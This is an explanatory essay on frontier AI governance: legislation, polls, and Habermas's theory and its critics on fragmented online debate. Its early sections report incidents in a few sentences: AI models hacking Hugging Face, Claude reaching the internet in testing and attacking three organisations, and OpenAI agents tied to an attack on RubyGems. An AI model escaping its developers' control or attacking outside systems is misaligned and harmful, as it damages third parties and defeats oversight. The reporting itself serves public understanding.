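# Public deliberation about frontier AI governance in fragmented online media

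## What is being decided about frontier AI, and what public debate should add

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. In late 2026 the term covers the newest models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a handful of competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI. Decisions about these systems affect people who will never use them. People debate those decisions largely online, in separate groups that each follow their own part of the subject. Democratic theorists have long asked whether a debate this divided can still produce collective decisions that people have reason to accept, and legislators now face that question in practice.

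A law on frontier AI needs a fixed test of which developers it covers, because the frontier keeps moving. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The total counts every arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, in the training run. Other proposals add a financial threshold. Anthropic published a framework in June whose rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and also have either yearly AI earnings above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both tests measure the size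 of a developer's effort, and Anthropic's would exclude a small firm even if its model were dangerous.

### Who decides now

Most decisions about frontier AI start inside companies, which choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has said that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* recounts both cases. The affected organisations had no say in how the companies ran those tests.

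Legislatures can overrule companies, though they often decide by letting a bill die. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

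Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models before release, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler analyses in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

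Some commitments on frontier AI have no legal force. In late September 2026, President Trump and officials from six technology companies signed a voluntary accord to "self-police", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

### The decisions still open

Technology leaders called for a slowdown in AI development during 2026, but the legal dispute is about the narrower issue of who may stop a release and on what grounds. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts explains that only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The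 Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Another question is who checks the companies' work. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge, says the AI Act requires makers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, as the Portuguese business newspaper ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). American lawmakers have yet to settle the basics. At a 1 December panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, said his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own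 auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure.

Liability is just as unsettled. When an AI agent (a model that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks on its own) breaks into someone's computers, the victim might sue the developer or the business that deployed the agent, and courts have few precedents for choosing between them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules, but legal experts warn that it may not be strong enough, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that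 could expose both the builders and the business users of agents to civil and criminal liability. Until a court or legislature acts, contracts can partly answer the question. One large provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, as the law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

The states and the national government also dispute which of them may make the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, as Broadband Breakfast recounts. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Trahan instead proposed "floor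 preemption", under which the federal law would override, or preempt, weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone must decide which laws count as more protective. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler told Keith's panel that he expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

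Countries have very few written agreements with each other on frontier AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Treasury Secretary Bessent in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, its aims include shared practices for testing advanced models and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Bessent also said in November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, so citizens of both countries have no text to examine.

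### Four people who follow AI

An illustrator, a parent, a woman who lives beside a planned data centre, and a security engineer might all tell a pollster that they follow AI closely.

The illustrator wants to know whether a company may train an image generator on her drawings without permission. She reads other artists and news of copyright lawsuits, and the people who will decide are mostly judges. The parent worries about what a chatbot might tell a lonely fourteen-year-old. He relies on a school message group and news stories about harm to children, and the people who will decide are state legislators. One bill, HB 286, would have required child protection plans for widely used chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach. The resident cares about water and electricity, and may not care which company's models the building will run. She follows the local paper, her neighbours' posts and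 the county planning board's agenda.

The engineer reads incident reports. In May 2026 RubyGems, a public code registry, had to pause new sign-ups after an attack involving hundreds of software packages. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later tied the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and that OpenAI has said it is investigating. The engineer might have lost a week of work to the attack, while the other three have probably never heard of RubyGems. All four could read about AI every day for a year without any two of them reading the same page.

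Political scientists would place them in four issue publics. An issue public is the part of the population that follows one particular issue closely and largely ignores others. The idea goes back to Philip Converse's 1964 essay "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics". Converse compared interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that many people's answers to policy questions changed from one interview to the next. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse concluded that only a minority held real and stable opinions on a given issue, that many of the rest were answering more or less at random, and that the minority changed with the issue.

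The boundaries can shift. Butler told Keith's panel that voters increasingly see AI, surveillance technology and data centres as connected. If he is right, the resident may have more in common with a privacy campaigner than with the engineer.

### What debate could add

The Carnegie Endowment observes, in a paper on the links between AI and democracy, that some accounts of democracy centre on citizen deliberation and others on representative institutions. Even on a purely representative account, elections leave a gap, because voters who choose a congressional candidate are not telling that candidate who should pay an auditor. If anything fills that gap, it is argument in the public sphere, meaning the places and media in which citizens form opinions on common affairs by hearing and answering one another.

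Deliberation means forming a judgement by exchanging and weighing reasons, rather than by bargaining or counting fixed preferences. In the preemption dispute, technology companies would be bargaining if they accepted audits in return for a single national rulebook, because no one would have to change their mind about audits. Legislators would be deliberating if they considered the argument that auditors will be lenient with clients who pay them, tested it against experience in other industries and revised their text.

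This matters for legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when it gives people, including those who lose, good reason to accept it, which is different from being popular. If the planning board approves the data centre, the resident still has some reason to accept the result if the board heard her objection about water and explained why it did not prevail. She has much less reason if she learns of the decision only when construction begins. A debate can give losers such reasons under four conditions: the media are independent, citizens and elites respond to one another, the people affected take part, and those who decide give an answer.

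The quality press (newspapers and magazines with their own reporting, editorial standards and national standing) matters most directly to the independence of the media. Companies must report safety incidents to the EU's AI Office, yet Virkkunen admitted to ECO and other journalists that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher most closely associated with the idea of the public sphere, made the stronger claim in 2006 that online debate serves democracy only when it gathers around the "focal points" of the quality press.

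"Focal point" has a different meaning in economics. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had arranged nothing and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. For Schelling, a focal point is an option that each person picks because they expect the others to pick it, even if it has no other merit. The threshold of 10^26 operations may work like this. HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act both use it, and a legislator drafting the next bill has an incentive to use it too, whether or not it is the best number. But Schelling was explaining how people coordinate without talking, so Habermas's sense of the term is the relevant one for public debate. In that sense, a focal point is a source or institution that separate groups all refer to, so that they discuss the same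 claims at the same time.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want more AI regulation, and polls that word the question differently get similar results. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026, two-thirds said the federal government is doing too little to regulate AI's growth and development, and 22% said it is doing "about the right amount". The share saying "too little" was 80% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans, according to the report that The Pulse of NH republished as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 66% want more regulation and 12% want less. In Georgia, university pollsters telephoned 1,000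 likely voters on 7–15 October and asked them to choose between more government regulation and letting companies regulate themselves. Nearly seven in ten chose government regulation, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

In a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

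Whom people say they trust to handle AI depends heavily on the options they are given. Asked to choose between the parties, 49% in the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll trusted neither, as did 39% in the poll that Labow describes. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, a new federal agency got 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. Yet 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The 33% and the 74% are compatible, since a person can want an agency to regulate AI and still trust other bodies more.

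Kris Rose, a former policy official at Meta, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) that few people agree on what to tackle first. In Labow's figures, eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The shares are similar in both parties, though the parties diverge on environmental harm and on competition with other countries. But respondents could call every one of those goals important, so the figures don't show which they would put first. When Navigator Research made people choose their top two concerns, answers were more divided, with 44% choosing safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% effects on society such as fake content and dependence on AI. The safety and security option combined scams and cyberattacks with AI threatening humanity. The ABC, Post and Ipsos poll asked about such dangers separately,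 and found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 33% a high risk of human extinction.

People can want AI regulated without caring much about it. In October, 21% of Navigator Research's respondents put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025 but far below the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living. An NBC exit poll in November found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. But voters did not have to choose between AI and other issues, and the question also covered data centres, which many people oppose for reasons that have little to do with frontier models. Converse's warning applies to all of these numbers. None of the questions above mentions preemption or who should pay an auditor,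 and many people answering a poll that did would never have thought about either.

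## Habermas's argument about isolated issue publics, and the replies

Jürgen Habermas thinks democracy needs "considered" public opinion, which he regards as better than "polled opinion", his term for the attitudes that polls count. A considered opinion, in his sense, is the reading of a disputed issue that a large part of the population finds most plausible in the light of the available information. Several can exist at once, because large groups go on disagreeing. In *Political Communication in Media Society*, Habermas (2006) explains how millions of people who never meet could arrive at such opinions, and why he doubts that the internet helps them.

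The article began as a lecture to communication researchers in Dresden. Habermas wanted to know whether political debate tends to produce better-founded decisions, as well as decisions that people accept. He found some encouragement in experiments by the political scientist Michael Neblo. Participants gave their opinions on issues like affirmative action and flat taxes, debated them in groups five weeks later, and gave their individual opinions again five weeks after that. Opinion moved in one direction instead of splitting into camps, and the changes reflected better information. But Habermas conceded that small groups give only limited support to a theory about whole nations, where most people watch debates rather than take part.

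### How a concern reaches a decision

Habermas puts parliaments, courts, agencies and the government at the centre of the political system. The public sphere lies at its edge, between those institutions and everyday conversation. A decision starts with people who feel some strain, such as a woman who lives beside a planned data centre and fears for her water supply. Her worry becomes a political issue when neighbours, associations or interest groups turn it into a demand on the state, perhaps for a limit on the water a data centre may draw.

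The demand then needs speakers whom the media will cover. Habermas considers journalists and politicians indispensable. He adds lobbyists, experts, advocates for general interests or for people who cannot make themselves heard, "moral entrepreneurs" who draw attention to neglected issues, and intellectuals who speak up without being asked. Politicians have the best access to the media, well-organised interests come next, and civil society groups are in the weakest position.

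Journalists select and shape what these speakers offer. The quality press has the most influence at this stage because other media pick up its news and commentary. This is a form of agenda-setting, in which one group's attention to an issue leads another group to pay attention to it. For example, the evening television news may cover a national newspaper's report on data centres and water, and so reach people who never read the newspaper.

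Audiences respond by talking, answering pollsters and voting. Everyone, including politicians, can look at what seems to be the prevailing opinion, reconsider and respond again. Habermas relies heavily on this capacity, which he calls the "reflexive" character of the public sphere. Powerful people will try to steer the debate, but under the right rules they can do so only by contributing issues, facts and arguments that others can reconsider. A government can learn from the resulting considered opinions which decisions citizens would accept as legitimate, and voters can learn which positions a reasonable person might hold.

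Debate in the public sphere is not binding. Voters choose representatives, and parliaments, courts and agencies then deliberate under formal rules and decide. Habermas gives deliberation three tasks in a democracy: gathering issues and information, testing the arguments for and against, and producing reasoned yes or no positions. He expects the public sphere to do mainly the first. Newspaper readers and television viewers need not deliberate in the full sense, because he expects deliberation to filter out bad contributions "only across the system as a whole".

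He also replies to the old complaint that voters know too little. He argues that people can form reasonable attitudes over the years from scraps of news they took in casually and have since forgotten.

This scheme only partly covers AI companies. Habermas treats business as a source of demands on the state, and he insists that economic power must pass through public argument before it becomes political pressure. That applies to a company's lobbying on a preemption bill but not to its own choice of which model to train or release, even though that choice affects the public just as a law would. To influence it, the resident's or the engineer's concern would have to reach the company's board, and Habermas describes only how concerns reach institutions that answer to voters.

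### The two conditions

The path works only if the media system is independent of outside powers, meaning that journalists follow their own professional standards instead of those of a government, a party or an owner. Habermas's example of a system that never achieved this is Italian public television in the first decades after the Second World War, when each major party recruited the staff of one of the three channels. Viewers got some variety but no independent programming. An independent press can also fail for a time. Before and after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the White House presented the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the start of a "war on terrorism". Habermas considers that clever politics, but he finds it more remarkable that no effective rival frame appeared. He thinks a responsible press would have supplied other media with more reliable news and alternative interpretations.

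The other condition is feedback between an informed elite debate and a responsive civil society. Citizens have to voice society's problems and respond to what elites say about them. Poverty and exclusion can prevent this by keeping people out of the debate, and commercial pressure can prevent it by turning politics into entertainment about personalities and conflicts, which leaves audiences cynical. In *The Networked Public Sphere*, Friedland, Hove and Rojas (2006) call the two conditions "media independence" and "communicative reflexivity". A country can meet one without the other. Its newspapers might be independent, for instance, while only the well educated read and respond to them.

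### The footnote on the internet

Habermas discussed the internet in a footnote. He wrote that online communication restores something broadcasting lacks by letting readers also write. But he saw an unequivocal gain for democracy only where it undermines censorship in authoritarian regimes. In liberal countries, he expected "millions of fragmented chat rooms" to break up large audiences with a common political focus into isolated issue publics. He therefore claimed that online debate helps democracy there only when it gathers around the quality press.

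Habermas's reasoning is very compressed, but it seems to run as follows. Governments and voters can respond only to a public opinion they can perceive. Such an opinion forms only when many people attend to the same issue at about the same time and hear the competing positions. National newspapers and political magazines make this possible because their editors pick a limited number of topics and other media follow. Online groups pick their own topics and share no editor, so they split the public's attention. They can therefore add to the common debate only by taking up what the quality press reports. If this is right, the illustrator, the parent, the resident and the engineer could each become very well informed about AI, and a legislator would still face four unrelated complaints.

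Habermas gave one example of online debate working as it should: Bildblog, a German website whose writers corrected errors in the newspaper *Bild*. In 2006 Bildblog sent the director of *Bild*'s online edition a bill for €2,088 for "services", on the grounds that its criticisms had improved the editors' work. Habermas called the website's role "parasitical" but credited it with a critical function.

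In *Habermas and/against the Internet*, the media scholar Axel Bruns (2007) objected that *Bild*, Germany's largest tabloid, hardly belongs to the quality press and that the bill was a stunt to attract attention. The first objection is more damaging than it might seem. The bloggers had a common subject because so many Germans read *Bild*, and they had errors to correct because its standards were low. A popular outlet can evidently attract shared attention without reliable editing, and a specialist journal may be reliably edited but reach few readers. Habermas's argument needs both shared attention and reliable editing, but in his example *Bild* supplied the audience while the bloggers corrected its errors.

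### What the 2022 essay adds

The internet, a footnote in Habermas's earlier work, is central to the argument of *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (Habermas, 2022). Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube make every user a potential author, with no editor between author and reader. Habermas compares this with printing, which made everyone a potential reader, and asks how long it took until everyone could read. People may learn to use the author's role well, but he thinks the quality of debate will suffer until they do.

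Habermas's new concern is how people's idea of the public sphere changes. He describes posts that strangers can read as semi-public, because they are no longer private correspondence but have met none of the standards required of a newspaper article. Groups that welcome agreement and reject dissent can close themselves off within this kind of communication. Their members may then see the national debate as one more camp rather than something that includes everyone. A newspaper correction then loses its effect on them, because they take it for an attack by the other side.

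When people no longer hear disagreement about their own topic, the harm is different from the one in the footnote, where people attend to different topics. The security engineer might ignore copyright and still argue every day with colleagues who think the danger from AI agents is exaggerated. An artists' group might follow every part of the AI debate and expel anyone who defends image generators. The Brazilian communication scholar Lycarião criticises other researchers for conflating such things. He separates the fragmentation of the public sphere from a mere increase in media choice, and argues that echo chambers (closed groups of like-minded people) and polarisation are often confused with both. The difference matters in practice because a newspaper that covered all sides of AI could tell the engineer about copyright but might do nothing for the artists' group.

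Habermas hypothesized that groups were closing themselves off, but said the data to test this were lacking. His figures concern media use. In Germany, the reach of printed newspapers and magazines fell from 60% in 2005 to 22% in 2020, and among people aged 14 to 29 it fell from 40% to 6%. Yet in a survey of EU countries at the end of 2019, 77% named television as a main source of national political news, against 20% for social media. Habermas also noted that television still took its main topics from what remained of the quality newspapers. So the quality press may have kept its influence over the topics of debate even though it had lost many of its direct readers. None of these figures can show whether social media users have given up on a common public sphere. Two years later, according to *Does Greater Media Choice Actually Fragment the Public Sphere?* (2024), an account of a conference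 talk by Lycarião, much of the scholarly discussion still rested on unverified assumptions.

Habermas nevertheless concluded that platforms should be legally liable for what they spread, even though they neither write nor edit it. Newspapers and broadcasters already have to correct false reports. *What Is Social Media's Place in Democracy?* objects that anyone who wants to restructure social media must first work out what place it should have in a democracy.

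### Whether online groups are isolated

Bruns's more serious charge was that Habermas had contradicted himself. In the body of the 2006 article, Habermas wrote that more people now take an interest in more issues, and that the overlap of issue publics "may even serve to counter trends of fragmentation". In the footnote, he described online issue publics as isolated and as a cause of fragmentation. Bruns saw no reason for the difference, arguing that people who join one online forum also take part in others and that hyperlinks connect discussions on separate sites. In a second post, *Habermas on the Internet (in more ways than one)*, Bruns (2007) called the concept of a public sphere useful but rejected the picture of communication as running in a line between centre and periphery.

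One possible defence of Habermas is that issue publics used to overlap because they shared a source. Someone who followed education policy in a general newspaper in 1990 would also have come across news about health and defence. People who get their news from a forum on a single subject lose that overlap. This argument removes the contradiction but weakens the footnote, because isolation then depends on what particular people read and doesn't follow from their being online.

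How much audiences overlap is an empirical question, but even a large overlap would not fully answer Habermas's worry. Suppose the engineer has children and belongs to a school message group. The other parents will hear about attacks on software registries only if the engineer mentions them. A hyperlink does not guarantee an exchange either, since people also link to things to mock them.

Bruns (2026) has since gone further, arguing in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* that worries about echo chambers "address the wrong problem". If groups are hostile even though they are thoroughly connected, putting them in touch will not be enough to make them deliberate. This counts heavily against Habermas's 2006 view that the problem was people attending to separate things. It counts less against the 2022 hypothesis, since members of a group can read their opponents' posts every day and still refuse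 to treat anything in them as a reason.

### Whether every part must gather around a common focus

The Norwegian media scholar Terje Rasmussen accepts that democracy needs a common focus but denies that every online discussion must share it. In *The Significance of Internet Communication in Public Deliberation*, Rasmussen (2009) distinguishes two faces of the public sphere. The "representational" face is the full variety of topics, styles and people, much of it online. The "presentational" face is the short list of common issues that prominent speakers debate before the political system. He calls the media that serve variety "media of diversity" and those that narrow the agenda, such as quality newspapers and some broadcast programmes, "media of focus". Topics can move between the two in either direction. On this view, a forum where engineers compare traces of an attack would be useful even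 if no newspaper had mentioned the attack yet.

Rasmussen, however, concedes much of Habermas's argument. He agrees that in almost all cases bloggers and online groups have political impact only when the mass media pick up their message, and he warns that discussions on the internet don't necessarily connect. He and Habermas disagree mostly about the order of events. Habermas wants online debate to gather around what the press has already reported, while Rasmussen allows it to begin elsewhere and reach the press later. Deciding between them therefore requires evidence about where issues start and how they spread.

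Friedland and colleagues also question Habermas's account of which way influence flows. Habermas describes communication as a liquid passing through filters, and they think this image suits the decades after the Second World War, when influence mostly flowed down from elites. They argue that as networks spread, more influence rises from below, and politicians may come to depend on it.

One reply on Habermas's behalf is that connections alone do not make a public. Trenz (2009), in *Digital Media and the Return of the Representative Public Sphere*, argues that a public sphere is "always more than a network", because its members need some picture of themselves as a collective with shared concerns. A legislator could read a thousand linked forums about AI and still not know what "the public" thought. This is a good argument for having some common point of reference, but a weaker one for newspapers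 in particular, since a parliamentary inquiry or a widely read scientific report might also provide one.

Theorists of deliberative systems ask instead how much of the deliberating any one part of a democracy has to do. Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors set out this approach in "A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy" (2012), judging each part by what it contributes to the whole. A protest march or a partisan magazine may be one-sided and still improve the wider debate by raising something others had missed. An illustrators' forum that never gives AI companies a fair hearing might collect evidence that a court later weighs against the companies' own.

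The systems view challenges Habermas's footnote with a principle he himself stated in 2006, that deliberation belongs to the system as a whole. By that principle, a chat room's value depends on whether anything useful from it reaches the rest of the system. But Habermas could reply that opposing arguments must still be weighed somewhere. If every forum is one-sided and no institution considers their arguments together, nobody deliberates, even if we call the arrangement a system. The systems view also makes bad forums easy to excuse, because a defender of almost any of them can imagine a benefit elsewhere.

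Mansbridge and her co-authors saw this risk and described several ways a whole system can fail. One is "decoupling", in which good reasons that arise in one part of the system never reach the others. An excellent public debate on who should pay AI auditors would be decoupled if the committee drafting the law took no notice of it.

### Whether separation is a loss

Nancy Fraser, an American philosopher, had rejected the ideal of a single public before social media existed. In her 1990 essay "Rethinking the Public Sphere", she argued that a common debate in an unequal society favours people who already feel at home in it. They set the tone and influence which matters count as public. Subordinated groups therefore do better if they also have their own arenas where they can work out what they want and find words for it. Fraser called these arenas "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example was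 the American feminist movement, with its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Feminists coined terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" for experiences that general debate had treated as private or not recognised.

Fraser thus denies that splitting a large audience must make democracy worse. Her argument could also apply to the illustrators, whose complaint may look like a small dispute over licence fees in a debate about productivity or competition with China. Among themselves, they might conclude that the issue is consent and return to the general debate with a stronger case.

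Dahlberg (2007), in *Rethinking the fragmentation of the cyberpublic*, extends the criticism to both sides of the dispute about online fragmentation. He argues that optimists and pessimists both want one inclusive public that reasons its way to consensus, and that both overlook the unequal power that produces such a consensus. The older media did not include everyone either. *A New Transformation of the Public Sphere?* (2024), a reply to Habermas's later work, rejects the premise that narrow and undemocratic forces in the media are new. This makes the press of 1990 a doubtful standard for judging later media.

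Habermas can accept much of Fraser's case. In the 2022 essay he mentions social movements that create counterpublics to correct the media's narrow vision, and he thinks they still share the common idea of what is public. Fraser saw counterpublics as places to regroup and as bases for campaigns aimed at everyone else. She never recommended permanent withdrawal, and she warned that some counterpublics are themselves undemocratic. *Modes of Recognition* (2024) observes that even Habermas's critics tend to assume a unified centre, usually political power, towards which groups try to move. The feminists' new words changed policy only after people outside the movement began using them.

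So a period of separation can be a gain if the group eventually rejoins the general debate and others listen. But this doesn't answer one part of Fraser's criticism, which is that admitting newcomers isn't enough if they must then argue entirely in other people's terms. A hearing on AI and copyright, for example, would hardly include the illustrators if it let them discuss only the size of the fee.

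### Who causes the division

Simone Chambers, a political theorist and one of Mansbridge's co-authors, doubts that technology is to blame for the division. She wrote *Deliberative democracy and the digital public sphere* (Chambers, 2023) for a symposium on the book version of Habermas's 2022 essay, and stated her thesis in the subtitle, "Asymmetrical fragmentation as a political not a technological problem". This contradicts two ideas that a reader might easily take from Habermas, namely that digital media are the main cause of the division and that they divide everyone to the same degree.

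Davis makes a related argument that digital communication has helped to produce a polarisation weighted towards the right, mainly by pushing apart the politicians, parties and news organisations that guide the public. Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts had found a similar imbalance in the United States in *Network Propaganda* (2018). They mapped links and shares among news sites and found an insular cluster on the right, while audiences from the centre to the left still paid attention to traditional professional media. Both audiences had access to the same internet, so technology alone can't explain the difference.

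Habermas could reply that he never blamed technology alone. He writes of the "limited contribution" that digital communication may make to the troubles of democracy, alongside inequality and economic crisis. He connects the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 with decades in which political elites had disappointed many citizens, and he also sees the light regulation of platforms as a political failure. The remaining disagreement is largely about remedies. If a party or media owner benefits from keeping an audience apart, a better newspaper or platform may attract other people but fail to reach that audience.

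### Four conditions for judging a debate

The four conditions under which a debate can give losers reason to accept a decision come from the arguments of Habermas and his critics, but this combination is the reference's own.

The first condition, which comes from Habermas, is that the media people rely on for shared information must be independent, reporting by their own professional standards. A government can violate this condition, and so can an AI company that funds, owns or supplies the outlets that cover it. The condition applies to any outlet or platform that a group treats as its main source, not only the quality press.

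Habermas's other requirement is feedback between elites and citizens. Experts, politicians and company leaders must hear and respond to what citizens think, and citizens must be able to reconsider their views in turn. A poll only starts this process, because the people who answer it don't learn what anyone thought of their answers.

Habermas and Fraser both call for the third condition, inclusion of those affected. In the 2022 essay, Habermas demands that everyone whom a decision may affect can take part as an equal. Fraser adds that formally admitting people can leave inequality untouched. The condition uses her test of whether people can raise a matter in their own terms. Groups can deliberate separately for a time and still meet it.

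The last condition is that decision-makers show they received the main arguments and give reasons for accepting or rejecting them. This responds to the systems theorists' problem of decoupling. Habermas comes close to this condition when he writes that citizens must be able to recognise a connection between their votes and what the government does. But that connection is not enough for frontier AI, where unelected companies make many of the decisions, so the condition applies to companies as well as to legislatures and agencies. It differs from feedback because a minister or chief executive can take part in public discussion for months and then decide without explaining why they rejected the objections.

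The four conditions do not include a common focal point, because requiring one would settle the question in Habermas's favour before anyone had looked at the evidence. If a debate without one met all four conditions, his claim would be wrong. If such debates regularly failed the feedback condition, or never drew an answer, he would have a strong case that some focal point is necessary, though he would still have to show that it must be a newspaper.

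## How separate the groups that argue about AI are

Researchers can roughly test Habermas's worry about isolated issue publics by counting how many people use both sources in a pair, how many links run between accounts or authors, and what share of those links stay inside a group. The same people can look divided on one measure and connected on another.

### Measuring separation

A shared audience is the easiest thing to count. *Mapping an Audience Centric World Wide Web* (2016) gives the example of 100 people, 20 of whom watch both Fox News and CNN on a given day, which makes the "audience duplication" between the two channels 20%. Two popular channels would share some viewers by chance, so researchers usually compare the duplication with the product of the two channels' reach. If half the population watches Fox News and 30% watches CNN, chance alone would give an overlap of 15%. The 20%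 in the example is higher, so the two audiences count as linked.

Audience overlap between two outlets does not show how people came to use both. Fox News and CNN share more of their audience than chance would predict, but *Pathways to Fragmentation* (2018) points out that very different routes could lead to the same overlap. Some viewers might switch from one channel to the other to compare their accounts of a story, while others might watch each for unrelated reasons.

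Links between people are more direct evidence of contact. Researchers may link two social media accounts when one reposts the other, or two scientists when they have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of these links that join members of the same group.

Homophily, the share of links that fall inside groups, indicates division only when it exceeds what random mixing would produce, and that depends on the groups' sizes. Suppose ten people have ten links among them, and eight of the links fall inside groups, so homophily is 80%. If the people form two groups of five, 20 of the 45 possible pairs lie inside a group, and random mixing would put only four or five links there on average. In that case, 80% indicates deep division. But if nine people belong to one group and one person to the other, 36 of the 45 pairs lie inside the large group, and random mixing would put eight links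 there on average. Homophily would then be about 80% even if nobody avoided the other group.

A homophily figure means little unless it is compared with a "null model", a version of the network in which group membership has no influence on who links to whom. One method keeps the links and shuffles the group labels among the people, perhaps a thousand times, to see how often the shuffled network looks as divided as the real one. Another redraws the links at random but keeps each person's number of links the same.

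The adaptive E-I index (AEI) accounts for group size by using the share of possible links that exist within groups and the share that exist between them. It divides the difference between these shares by their sum. For example, if two groups of five members have four links inside each group and two links between them, 40% of the possible links within groups exist and 8% of those between groups, which gives a score of 0.67. A score of 0 means the two shares are equal, and a score of 1 means the groups have no links to each other.

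### How far news audiences overlap

Audiences for news in general overlap more than talk of echo chambers suggests. In *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?*, Fletcher and Nielsen used 2016 survey data to compare print, television and online audiences in six countries. They found no evidence that online audiences are more fragmented than offline ones, and in some countries online audiences were significantly less fragmented. They took their method from James Webster and Thomas Ksiazek, who examined 236 American television and online outlets in 2009 and found that almost every outlet, however small, shared some of its audience with almost every other.

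Fletcher and Nielsen found less audience overlap in Denmark and the United Kingdom, where a few very widely used sources dominate, than in the United States and Spain. This fits awkwardly with Habermas's argument, because a source that nearly everyone uses is close to what he means by a focal point. But such a source adds little to this kind of overlap score, because chance already predicts that most readers of any small outlet will use it too. A country can therefore look fragmented by the standard measure and still have a source that nearly everyone uses.

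People who share a source may also read different articles in it. The resident and the security engineer could subscribe to the same national newspaper and never open the same article about AI. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) addresses this by measuring overlap in topics instead of outlets. It treats the 14 most widely read of 58 news topics in October and early November 2024 as a shared core, and reports that AI search led readers to consume more of that core. However, the averages behind this result reflect both how many people read anything at all and how much their reading overlaps.

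Partisan separation in the United States is greater in television news than in online news. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* found that 17.1% of Americans were segregated by party through their television news and 4.2% through their online news. A partisan television diet had about a one in four chance of lasting six months, compared with about one in twenty for a partisan online diet. The data exclude smartphones and news read directly on social media, where much of the argument about AI takes place. The pattern may not hold outside the United States, since other researchers who compared twelve countries found that online news audiences were more politically polarised than offline ones in most of them.

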